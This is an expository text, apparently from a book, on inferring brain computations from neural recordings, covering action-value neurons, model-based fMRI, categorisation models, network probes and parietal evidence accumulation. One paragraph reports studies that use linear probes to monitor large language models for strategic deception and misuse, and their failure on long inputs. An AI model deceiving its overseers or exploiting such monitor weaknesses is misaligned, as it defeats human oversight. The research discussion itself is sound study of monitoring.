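On trial 1, for example, the left value rises by 0.2 × 0.5, from 0.50 to 0.60. On trial 2 it falls by 0.2 × 0.6, to 0.48.

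The experimenter sees only the choices and rewards, so must first estimate α and β from them. With the settings in the table, the rat's three choices had a joint probability of 0.50 × 0.56 × 0.51, or about 0.14. A computer tries other settings and keeps the pair that makes the whole session's choices most probable. The experimenter then uses that pair to run the model on the rat's actual choices and rewards, which gives a left and a right value for every trial.

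The last step is a regression. The experimenter counts a neuron's spikes on each trial and fits the equation

spikes = a₀ + a₁ Q_left + a₂ Q_right + noise

A coefficient counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which should happen by chance about one time in twenty. A neuron with a significant coefficient for exactly one of the two values is called an "action-value neuron". Much of the evidence linking dopamine to reward learning comes from the same three steps, with prediction errors in place of values.

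### Action-value neurons reconsidered

Several prominent studies used this method on the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward, and reported that 10 to 40 per cent of its neurons represented action values. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) tested the method on simulated neurons, where it was known whether each neuron represented an action value.

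They simulated a learner that followed the update rule above. Each session had about 174 trials, divided into four blocks with different reward probabilities. They then simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates depended on one action value, with realistic noise in the spike counts. The standard test detected 42 per cent of them. Next they simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task, and paired each with a session. The test also labelled 42 per cent of these as action-value neurons. The expected false-alarm rate was just under 10 per cent, because each neuron was tested twice at the 5 per cent significance level.

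The false alarms arise because both series change slowly. A neuron might fire less and less during the first half of a session and then recover, perhaps because the animal's alertness does the same. If the left arm yields little reward in the first half and more in the second, the neuron's activity and the left value will fall and recover together. The regression treats this single coincidence as 174 independent trials that agree. It therefore underestimates how much the coefficient would vary by chance, and too many results count as significant. Doubling the number of blocks left the false-alarm rate as high as before. For randomly drifting neurons, the rate should even rise with more trials, because the estimated error shrinks as if the trials were independent.

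The activity of real neurons drifts enough for this to matter. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and paired them with action values from their simulated learner. The test classified 36 per cent of the motor cortex neurons and 23 per cent of the auditory cortex neurons as "action-value neurons", although the anaesthetised rats were not making choices and could not have been tracking the simulated learner's rewards.

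A stricter test than ordinary regression compares a neuron with action values from many other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that represents value should match its own session better than nearly all the others, whereas a drifting neuron should match them all about equally well. On simulated neurons, the test found 29 per cent of the true cases and reduced false alarms to the chance level. It was then applied to 214 neurons recorded from rats in an earlier experiment on the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The share classified as action-value neurons fell from 32 per cent under ordinary regression to 3.6 per cent.

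### Values or policy

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* raises a second problem, which would remain even if neurons never drifted. An animal can learn which arm to choose without estimating the value of either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a learner, whose single internal variable, W, represents how strongly it leans towards one action. A reward strengthens the leaning towards the action just taken, and a missed reward weakens it. The probability of choosing an action, called the policy, depends only on W.

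Nothing in this learner corresponds to Q_left or Q_right, but an experimenter can still fit the action-value model to its choices and get a pair of values for every trial. The policy goes up with one of these values and down with the other, so a neuron that represents the policy is correlated with both. Because spike counts are noisy, often only one of the two correlations is significant. The standard test then treats the other as absent, and it misclassified 38 per cent of simulated policy neurons as action-value neurons. Adding the animal's choice to the regression, a common precaution, reduced this only to 36 per cent.

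Models can mimic each other in neural recordings as well as in behaviour. Because two models fit the same choices, their internal variables are correlated with each other and with the same neurons.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest using the sum of the two action values to distinguish policy neurons from action-value neurons. If the two values vary equally, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference, so a policy neuron's activity should correlate only with the difference, while an action-value neuron's should correlate with both. To remove the effect of slow changes, the experiment has to mix the different reward probabilities from trial to trial, with a cue for each. In simulation, 32 per cent of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5 per cent of policy neurons and 0.2 per cent of drifting ones. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also admit that no such test can exclude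 every alternative. A neuron's activity might follow any weighted mixture of the two values, or their ratio, and researchers have to decide which mixtures count as an "action value".

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They first simulated neurons that had no relation to value but whose activity carried over from trial to trial as much as that of their real neurons. With the simplest regression, just over 10 per cent of the simulated neurons falsely appeared to encode value, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. This excess was much smaller than the one produced by randomly drifting neurons.

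They then tried four stricter tests, all of which kept false alarms near 5 per cent. One was the comparison with other sessions. In two others, they scrambled the timing of the slow and fast fluctuations in the neuron's own record while preserving their size, then checked whether the real record matched the values better than the scrambled ones did. Under these two tests, seven of the eight rat brain areas, all but the dorsolateral striatum, had more action-value neurons than chance would produce. The comparison with other sessions gave lower numbers, though still above chance in several areas, including the striatum.

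Shin and colleagues have a good explanation for the lower numbers. In their experiments, the better arm switched sides at every block, and every block was about 40 trials long. The action values in one session therefore tended to rise and fall with those in another, or to rise as the others fell. As a result, the activity of a true action-value neuron could correlate with the values from many other sessions almost as well as with those from its own. How much this contributed to the drop from 32 to 3.6 per cent in the other rats depends on how similar their sessions were.

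The results in the reply are less decisive about policy than its title suggests. Depending on the area, between 26 and 63 per cent of the rats' action-value neurons also correlated with the sum of the two values, and between 13 and 43 per cent correlated with the difference. At most 23 per cent in any area correlated with an action value but with neither the sum nor the difference. The monkeys' neurons were similarly mixed. There is good evidence that activity in these areas correlates with value for reasons other than drift, but much weaker evidence that the rat's brain computes Q_left and Q_right and then compares them, because a population that carries every mixture of the two is compatible with many ways of choosing.

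### How much does the learning rate matter?

Most recordings from people come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The method is the same, but uses the blood signal instead of the spike count. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, asked what happens when the experimenter uses the wrong learning rate.

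Suppose a brain area really does carry a variable from the model, and the experimenter looks for it with a wrongly computed version. If both versions are scaled to the same spread, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by ρ, the correlation between the two versions. Everything therefore depends on ρ. When the chance of reward stays fixed, Wilson and Niv showed that the prediction errors computed with learning rates α₁ and α₂ have the correlation

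ρ = (α₁ + α₂) √((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂))

For learning rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the correlation is 0.87. In the table's three trials, the prediction errors were 0.50, −0.60 and 0.50 with α = 0.2, and would have been 0.50, −0.90 and 0.50 with α = 0.8. The correlation is high because the learning rate changes the size of the errors, but the reward largely determines their sign. Even in the worst case, with one rate near 0 and the other near 1, the correlation is about 0.7.

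Researchers can therefore find where in the brain prediction errors appear even with a badly estimated learning rate, but the same insensitivity is a serious problem when they want to know what the area computes. A learner with a rate near 0 hardly changes its expectation, so its "prediction error" is roughly the reward minus a constant. Activity in an area that responds to reward but predicts nothing will therefore correlate at 0.7 or more with a prediction error computed at any learning rate.

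Wilson and Niv confirmed the point with scans of 16 people from an earlier experiment with fixed rewards. They looked at the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, and computed the model's variables with every learning rate from 0.01 to 1. For most people, the log-likelihoods for the best and worst rates differed by less than 2, which statisticians regard as barely worth mentioning, so the brain data were close to useless for choosing between versions of the model.

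Results from a second dataset, in which the rewards drifted over time, were more sensitive to the learning rate, partly because the signal was much stronger. Activity in the same patch of prefrontal cortex correlated significantly with prediction error when Wilson and Niv assumed a low learning rate, and with value when they assumed a high one. The function a researcher reported for that patch would therefore have depended on which rate they had picked beforehand.

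Experimenters can partly remedy this by testing separately for the two components of a prediction error. A signal that carries the error should rise with the reward and fall with the expected value. Experimenters can also design the rewards so that ρ is low for the versions they want to compare, and check this by simulation before scanning anybody.

A wrong learning rate can still create a false difference between groups. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a rate of 0.4. Both groups' simulated brains responded equally strongly to prediction errors, but the patients' response appeared significantly different when the analysis assumed a rate of 0.3 for everyone, as some psychiatric studies have done. The gap was 0.68 standard deviations, and it grew to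 1.96 when the analysis tested the expected value separately. Testing the expected value separately is a good check on what a signal carries, but it increases the error that a wrong learning rate causes in group comparisons.

### Prototypes and exemplars

Wilson and Niv compared versions of one model and left open how well imaging can distinguish different models. Their formula for the estimated effect suggests that this depends on how strongly the models' inner variables correlate. In a long dispute about categories, the competing models differ much more in their inner variables than in the choices they predict.

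People learn to sort unfamiliar objects into categories A and B from labelled examples. According to prototype theory, they form an average of each category and compare new objects with the two averages. According to exemplar theory, they store the individual examples and compare new objects with all of them. Psychologists have fitted both models to behaviour for more than thirty years without settling which theory is correct.

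Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, trained 20 people to sort nine objects, then scanned them as they sorted those and seven new ones. Behaviour favoured one of the two models in only one person. To analyse the brain data, Mack and colleagues used an internal model variable called representational match, the total similarity between the object on the screen and everything the model has stored in both categories.

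The total match can distinguish models that predict the same choices, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each model's probability of answering A is the object's similarity to A divided by the sum of its similarities to A and B. The object is the exact average of category A, but no training example looked quite like it. The prototype model might give it similarities of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and the exemplar model 0.45 and 0.05. Both models answer A with a probability of 90 per cent, because the choice depends only on the ratio of the similarities. But the total match is the sum of the similarities, which is 1.0 in the prototype model and 0.5 in the exemplar model.

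Mack and colleagues trained a pattern-recognition program to predict each model's match from activity across the whole brain. They tested the procedure on simulated voxels that encoded one model's match or the other's, and it identified the right model each time. In the real data, the exemplar model's match was easier to predict for 13 people and the prototype model's for one, with no difference for the remaining six. The average correlation between predicted and actual match was 0.67 for the exemplar model and 0.46 for the prototype model, so brain activity also predicted the prototype model's match moderately well.

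Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, used a different task and got a different result. They analysed 29 people who learned two species of cartoon animal, each defined by eight features. Early in learning, behaviour did not distinguish between the models for 66 per cent of participants, but by the final test the prototype model best fitted the behaviour of 66 per cent. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus correlated with the prototype model's match, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex correlated with the exemplar model's. In the final test, only the correlations with the prototype model remained.

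Bowman and colleagues conclude that people can hold both kinds of representation at once. Their evidence is stronger for the exemplar areas, where activity followed the exemplar match significantly better than the prototype match. In the two prototype areas, the difference during learning was not significant. They also had to exclude three people because the two models' variables were correlated above 0.9, an extreme case of Wilson and Niv's problem.

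Later work disagrees about where the signals are. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* reports prototype signals mainly in visual and parietal areas, and positive evidence against them in the hippocampus and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, also found prototype signals in parietal cortex, where Bowman and colleagues had found exemplar signals. The tasks differed, and people may well change strategy with the task, but if an area's apparent role changes from study to study, the correlation does not reliably show what the area does.

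The categorisation studies show that recordings can discriminate between models when behaviour cannot, but only between the models being compared. The whole-brain result of Mack and colleagues is also limited because it shows that a program can work out the exemplar match from brain activity, which does not establish that the brain itself worked it out.

### Probes in artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks have raised the same doubt for longer and more explicitly. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from a system's internal activity. The researcher runs the network on thousands of inputs, saves the activity of one layer each time, and labels each record with the variable's true value. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the records and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the layer's activity contains enough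 information to recover the variable.

The pairs task shows how this can mislead. Suppose a layer only copies the four input digits, and a researcher wants to know whether it holds "pair 2 same". A small neural network used as a probe can learn to compare A3 with A4 and read the variable perfectly, but the probe has then computed the variable itself, because the layer compares nothing. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted values and apply a threshold, gets at most three of the four combinations of A3 and A4 right on the same layer. It can read the variable perfectly from the small network with two subtracting units for each pair, because their outputs add up to 0 when the objects match and 1 when they differ.

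In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a fixed, random label. ELMo could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71 per cent and the neural network about 93. The neural network probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo had learned, because the probe did nearly as well on random labels.

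Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and recommend probes for which it is large. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a deliberately weak probe underestimates the information in a layer, and that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can find. They are right, but information is the wrong thing to measure here. A layer cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, so with a perfect probe the raw text would always do at least as well as the network. It is more useful to test whether the network has put the variable into a form that its later layers can easily use, and restricting the probe makes sense for that test.

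Linear probes are not a complete safeguard either, because a layer with many random connections mixes its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can often find a useful combination. It is therefore sensible to compare the results with those from an untrained copy of the same network. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A probe with one hidden layer read the state of each square with an error of under 2 per cent in the trained network, against about 26 per cent in an untrained one. Linear probes had errors above 20 per cent even in the trained network, because the researchers had chosen the wrong variable. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes work almost perfectly if the labels are "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece" instead of "black"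 and "white".

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) by training networks on language tasks for which a certain property, such as verb tense, was useless. Probes could still decode the property with accuracy well above chance.

Probes have since come to be used to monitor large language models, where it matters less whether the model uses the information a probe detects. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the best probe detected between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged it too unreliable as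 a defence, partly because a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing probes for misuse performed poorly when they moved from short inputs to long ones. A probe that detects only a correlate of a variable can still work as a monitor as long as the two occur together, but it isn't enough to support a claim of implementation. Failure on a new kind of input is a reason to suspect that a probe is detecting only a correlate.

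### Comparing whole representations

Researchers use a probe to look for one named variable. When the model is itself a large neural network, as in vision research, it has thousands of internal variables and few have names, so researchers instead compare the whole pattern of activity in the model with that in the brain, usually in one of two ways.

The first measure is a regression score. The researcher presents the same images to the brain and the model, then finds, for each recorded neuron, the weighted sum of the model's unit activities that best predicts the neuron's response. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fitting, and researchers usually report the median across neurons. Public rankings such as Brain-Score rank vision networks by such scores.

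The second way compares how differently each system responds to the two images in a pair, so it doesn't require matching units to neurons. The researcher measures this difference for every pair and records it in a similarity matrix, which covers 4,950 pairs for a hundred images. Each system gets its own matrix, and the score is the agreement between the two matrices. Mack and colleagues used this method to locate their exemplar signals. They used the exemplar model to compute how different each pair of objects should seem, with extra weight on the features each person attended to, and found matching patterns in lateral occipital, parietal and prefrontal areas. When they left out the weights, only early visual cortex matched.

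Both scores measure resemblance well. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether the scores can also reveal how a system works. They replaced the brain with an artificial network of known architecture and checked whether the best-scoring candidate had the same architecture. The candidates included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image; a transformer, which uses attention to combine distant parts of an image; and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back. The test had no noise, 3,000 recorded units per layer, and a candidate with exactly the right architecture, which made the conditions far better than in any experiment on a brain.

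The regression score was highest for the correct architecture in most layers, but in several layers of three of the networks it was highest for a wrong one. CORnet-S, a recurrent network, scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, so a neuroscientist with these results would have wrongly inferred feedback. Centered kernel alignment, a measure closely related to similarity matrices, was highest for the correct architecture every time, though sometimes by a narrow margin.

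Han and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which no candidate exactly matched the target. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks to see whether the scores could identify each target's family. The two families' average scores differed significantly for most layers, but not for 10 of the 54 under regression or 15 under kernel alignment. Scores also varied so much within each family that a researcher who tested only one or two networks from each could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Natural images separated the candidates better than pictures of texture and noise, and recording more units also improved the separation.

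They found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted responses in the monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicted those of another AlexNet trained from different random starting values. Nobody thinks the visual cortex is as similar to an AlexNet as a second AlexNet is, so the regression score has evidently saturated and can't distinguish the two cases.

### One brain as the standard for another

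A raw score such as 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how high a perfect model would score. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using other brains as the standard. To pass, a model must match an animal's behaviour and internal activity as closely as another animal of the same species does.

The researcher can choose any measure of how far apart two sets of responses are, and uses it to compare every pair of animals and then the model with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the animal-to-animal distances and the model-to-animal distances, and the model-to-animal distances are not systematically larger.

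Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between individuals in the mouse's visual cortex and in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area for recognising objects. Models remain far below the agreement between individuals in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex and in human hearing. Researchers can use this comparison to identify datasets that no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Feather and colleagues argue that researchers should replace those datasets and stop chasing small improvements on them.

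Passing the test is weaker evidence than its name suggests. A statistical test may find no difference because there is too little data, which is likely with only a handful of animals. Treating that result as a match repeats the mistake that led to policy neurons being classified as action-value neurons, when a correlation too weak to detect was counted as no correlation. Noisy or sparse recordings also make animals look less alike, which lowers the standard a model has to meet. Feather and colleagues reply that these are faults of the data, and that a model should be tested with new stimuli and new measures after each pass. That is fair, but any single pass then shows only that the recordings so far have not revealed a difference.

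The result also depends on the measure. Under regression, a model with the wrong architecture could reach the standard, as the networks in Han and colleagues' experiment did. Defenders of the test can reply that it is meant to compare representations, not to identify the wiring. That limits what it can show about implementation, because different computations can produce the same representation, and a claim that the brain implements a model covers the steps of the computation as well as its states.

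Jenelle Feather and her colleagues had earlier developed a more searching comparison in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded a network's response to a natural image or sound at some layer, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same response there and, as a result, in every later layer. The adjusted noise is called a model metamer. If human perception discards the same information as the network, people should recognise the metamer too. But metamers from the late layers of most networks looked or sounded close to noise to people. Networks with similar scores on the usual brain comparisons differed widely in how recognisable their metamers were. A regression score averages over stimuli chosen in advance, so it can miss differences that appear only with stimuli nobody would think to include.

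*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) also reports, using a simulated zebrafish, that models can be accurate on familiar stimuli without capturing the mechanism. A search guided by a language model found models of the fish's neural activity that predicted held-out data of the same kind more accurately than any previous model. These models failed on new kinds of stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. The search recovered the mechanism once the researchers supplied information about the circuit's structure, which correlation with the recorded activity had not provided.

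## Evidence accumulation in parietal cortex: recording a variable, then silencing it

Since the late 1990s, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) has been the best-known candidate for holding the running total in the moving-dots task. LIP is a part of the monkey's parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements.

In the monkey version of the task, the animal reports the direction of the dots by looking at one of two targets. Each LIP neuron responds to one part of the visual field, called its response field. Experimenters place one target there and the other on the opposite side.

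Huk and Meister (2012) review these recordings in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which sends motion signals to LIP, fire at a fairly steady rate that depends on the strength and direction of the motion. In LIP, the firing rate climbs gradually before the monkey chooses the target in the neuron's response field and falls before it chooses the other target. Stronger motion makes the ramp steeper. When monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready, the rising ramps all reached about the same level just before the eye movement, regardless of motion strength.

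The integration model of the dots task, usually called the drift-diffusion model, has a running total that behaves the same way. The drift is the steady push from the motion, the diffusion is the accumulated noise, and the common level before the eye movement corresponds to the bound.

### Ramps or steps

The ramps were averages over many trials, and averaging can produce a ramp even if no single trial contains one. Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second on each of four trials, after 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds respectively. Its average rate across the trials rises in steps from 10 to 15, 20, 25 and finally 30. With hundreds of trials, the rise would look smooth.

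Latimer, Yates and colleagues tested this possibility in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015), using 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In their ramping model, a hidden firing rate drifts noisily towards an upper bound. In their stepping model, the rate jumps once, up or down, at a random time. They fitted both models to the spikes on individual trials and compared them with a score that, like the BIC, penalises flexibility. The stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons. The difference was large enough to be strong evidence for steps in 25 neurons and for ramps in six. Both models reproduced the average ramps well, so the older analyses could not distinguish between them.

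If each neuron's firing rate jumps only once, the rate is not a running total of the evidence. It might signal a decision already made in another area.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, replied that neither interpretation of the steps fits other data. If the steps mark the end of the decision, they should line up when researchers align the trials to the monkey's response, but the activity still rises gradually. If different neurons step at different moments during the decision, late evidence should have less effect, because more neurons have already stepped. But in an experiment that replaced the dots with a sequence of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence, the effect of a shape on firing did not shrink over the sequence. They also objected that the ramping model had to start accumulating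 at a fixed time, while the stepping model could jump at any time.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a more specific fault in the ramping model, which had an upper bound but no lower one. Strong motion away from the response field therefore drove its predicted firing rate down to nearly zero. Real neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second, so every late spike counted against the ramping model. To show how much this mattered, they simulated neurons that did ramp. The model comparison identified almost all of the simulated datasets correctly, but when they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same neurons, it strongly favoured the stepping model.

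Latimer's co-author Jonathan Pillow and colleagues defended the original finding. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* later modelled the randomness of spikes more realistically in both models, and stepping still fitted more neurons than ramping did. It then extended the ramping model and concluded that LIP neurons show both kinds of dynamics. A neuron firing at 10 spikes per second produces only about five spikes in half a second, so it isn't surprising that the conclusion depended on details such as a lower bound.

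### Averaging over neurons instead of trials

Latimer and colleagues had said that settling the question would take recordings from many neurons at once. This was difficult because LIP neurons with the same response field are scattered through the area. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that overcomes this problem. It has 4,416 recording sites along a 45-millimetre shank, of which 384 can record at a time. In LIP it typically picks up 50 to 250 neurons, including 10 to 35 whose response fields cover the same target. Averaging over those neurons gives a usable signal for a single decision.

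Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, used probes of this kind in eight sessions with two monkeys. On single trials, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity wandered rather than climbing steadily, and the traces from different trials spread apart.

If this wandering is diffusion, its variance across trials should grow in proportion to time, and its values at an earlier time *s* and a later time *t* should have a correlation of √(*s*/*t*). With six evenly spaced samples, the first and second should correlate at 0.71, the first and sixth at 0.41, and the fifth and sixth at 0.91. Steinemann and colleagues took six samples over 300 milliseconds on 5,927 trials with little or no net motion. After they allowed for smoothing and unrelated noise, the correlations closely followed the predicted pattern. The variance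 grew, but more slowly towards the end, as it should if a bound cuts off the highest values.

These statistics rule out smooth ramps that differ only in slope, because any two samples from such ramps would be perfectly correlated. They don't rule out steps, because if all the neurons jumped together once per trial, at a uniformly random time and with up and down equally likely, the variances and correlations would be the same as for diffusion. The traces themselves are better evidence against simultaneous jumps, because they meander. But individual neurons could still step at different times within a trial, as Latimer and colleagues pointed out, because their sum would look gradual.

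The summed signal also predicted the monkey's choice about as well as the total in a drift-diffusion simulation predicted the simulated choices. One fixed set of weights worked nearly as well as weights chosen separately for each moment, so a single number captures most of the information the neurons carry about the choice. This is strong variable correspondence, and at the population level the evidence favors ramps.

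### Silencing LIP

Silencing an area can affect choices in two ways, which a standard equation separates. If *s* is the strength of the motion, positive when it favours the target on the affected side, the probability of choosing that target is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + ks)))

*k* is the animal's sensitivity to motion and *b* is its bias. The table uses invented values, with *k* = 1 and *b* = 0 before silencing.

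| Motion *s* | Before silencing | Sensitivity cut by 68.5% | Bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 35% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 73% |

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons firing. For each neuron, they calculated how well its firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was identical, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so from correlation alone, LIP looked much more closely related to the decision.

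The silencing results showed the opposite pattern. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity by 68.5 per cent over six sessions. Silencing LIP cut it by 3.7 per cent over 21 sessions, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and did not bias their choices. The drug did work in LIP. Electrodes a millimetre away confirmed that the neurons were silenced, and when the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often.

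Katz and colleagues also looked for compensation and found no sign of recovery within or across sessions. In six further sessions they put both targets on the affected side, so that the intact hemisphere would be less able to compensate, and again found no clear effect.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) got a different result by silencing about one and a half times as much tissue and following the monkeys' choices trial by trial. Two monkeys judged which way dots moved, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three received muscimol, and the fourth had been given a gene that let the drug clozapine suppress the neurons.

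In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they were right on only about 60 per cent of trials when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was. In most sessions the bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also shrank from one session to the next. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout, so the improvement did not come from the neurons recovering. Two of the monkeys were tested at the end of sessions and still preferred fruit on the unaffected side, so their recovery was specific to the task they had been practising.

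Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the 2016 experiment left too many of the relevant neurons working. In one of their own sessions, they injected 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20 and saw no effect on behaviour, which supports this explanation. But it was that monkey's fourth session, and it may have learned to compensate by then. They also suggest that the conspicuous motion in the earlier display discouraged the monkeys from integrating evidence. This explanation is less persuasive because Katz and colleagues used sequences of seven motion pulses, as in the experiment where Hyafil and colleagues found that monkeys integrate.

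LIP's contribution is harder to determine. Silencing it consistently biased the monkeys' choices but did not consistently reduce their sensitivity. The dots were on the unaffected side, so the monkeys had no trouble seeing them. Drift-diffusion can explain the bias if two totals race each other, one for each target, and LIP in each hemisphere holds the total for the target on the opposite side. But the monkeys would also be biased if silencing LIP made them undervalue one side of space, whether or not LIP adds up evidence.

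### What a silencing result can mean

The pairs task shows why a null result is hard to interpret. Suppose an engineer builds the circuit with a spare copy of "pair 2 same" that takes over whenever the main copy is silenced. Silencing the main copy then changes no answers, even though the circuit uses it on every ordinary trial. Silencing a part the circuit never uses would give the same result.

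The 2016 LIP result could therefore mean that the decision doesn't use LIP, that other areas take over when LIP fails, or that several areas already hold the running total. The time course helps to separate these explanations. If the decision doesn't use LIP, or if other areas already hold the total, performance should be normal from the first trial. If other areas have to adjust before they can take over, there should be a deficit that fades, which is what Jeurissen and colleagues found. As they put it, "causation does not imply necessity". Averaging over a long session, or over many sessions, can easily hide the early deficit that shows causation.

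A positive result needs just as much care, because silencing one area can disturb distant areas that depend on it, an effect called diaschisis, and may also make the animal less alert. Katz and colleagues controlled for alertness by moving the dots to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons did not serve, and performance returned to normal in the same session. This is a good control for general impairment, but it doesn't show which variable the area carries, because silencing removes everything the area does at once.

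Electrical stimulation adds activity instead of removing it. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating LIP neurons slightly biased monkeys towards the corresponding target and changed their response times by about as much as a shift in the running total of evidence would. Katz and colleagues object that stimulation also activates connected areas, and that explanations other than accumulation also fit the results.

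### A more specific prediction

Silencing a brain area is more informative when a model predicts an unusual combination of effects. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, used this approach to study the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input from LIP and helps to produce eye movements. Activity in the two areas looks similar when averaged over trials. On single trials, however, LIP showed drift-diffusion, while the colliculus showed sudden bursts. Stine and colleagues proposed that the brain uses these bursts to detect that the total in LIP has reached the bound.

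If so, silencing the colliculus on one side should raise the bound for one target. The monkey should choose that target less often and take longer when it does. It should also become more sensitive to the motion, because it waits for more evidence.

All three effects appeared. In the fitted model, the bound rose by 31.9 per cent after muscimol and by 6.6 per cent after salt water. Choices of the affected target slowed by 0.18 seconds, whereas simple eye movements to it slowed by only 0.05 seconds. LIP activity just before the decision rose from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes per second, as expected if the total must reach a higher bound. General damage is unlikely to make a monkey more sensitive, though it could explain slow and biased choices. However, sensitivity also rose somewhat in the salt-water sessions, and the model needed an extra shift in the evidence to account for the whole bias. The results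 still support a particular step of the model much more strongly than a drop in performance would have.

### Three regions of the rat brain

Most searches for the running total assume that the brain area holding it accumulates evidence the way the whole animal appears to. DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024) tested that assumption in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*. Their rats heard clicks from the left and the right, and had to turn to the side with more. The data covered 37,179 choices by 11 rats, with recordings from 141 neurons.

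In their model, a total *a* changes from moment to moment according to

change in *a* = λ*a* dt + (right clicks − left clicks) + noise

and stops changing if it reaches a bound. The parameter λ determines how the effect of a click changes with time. If λ is zero, every click counts equally. If it is −1 per second, the total is leaky, with a time constant of one second. If it is +1, the total is unstable, and a click heard a second ago has 272 per cent of its original effect. DePasquale and colleagues fitted the model once to choices alone, and once to choices and spikes together, separately for each region.

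| Region | Neurons | Rats | Accumulation in the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal orienting fields | 68 | 5 | Unstable, with a low bound, so early clicks dominate |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 25 | 3 | Leaky, so recent clicks count more |
| Anterior-dorsal striatum | 48 | 3 | Close to perfect, slightly leaky |

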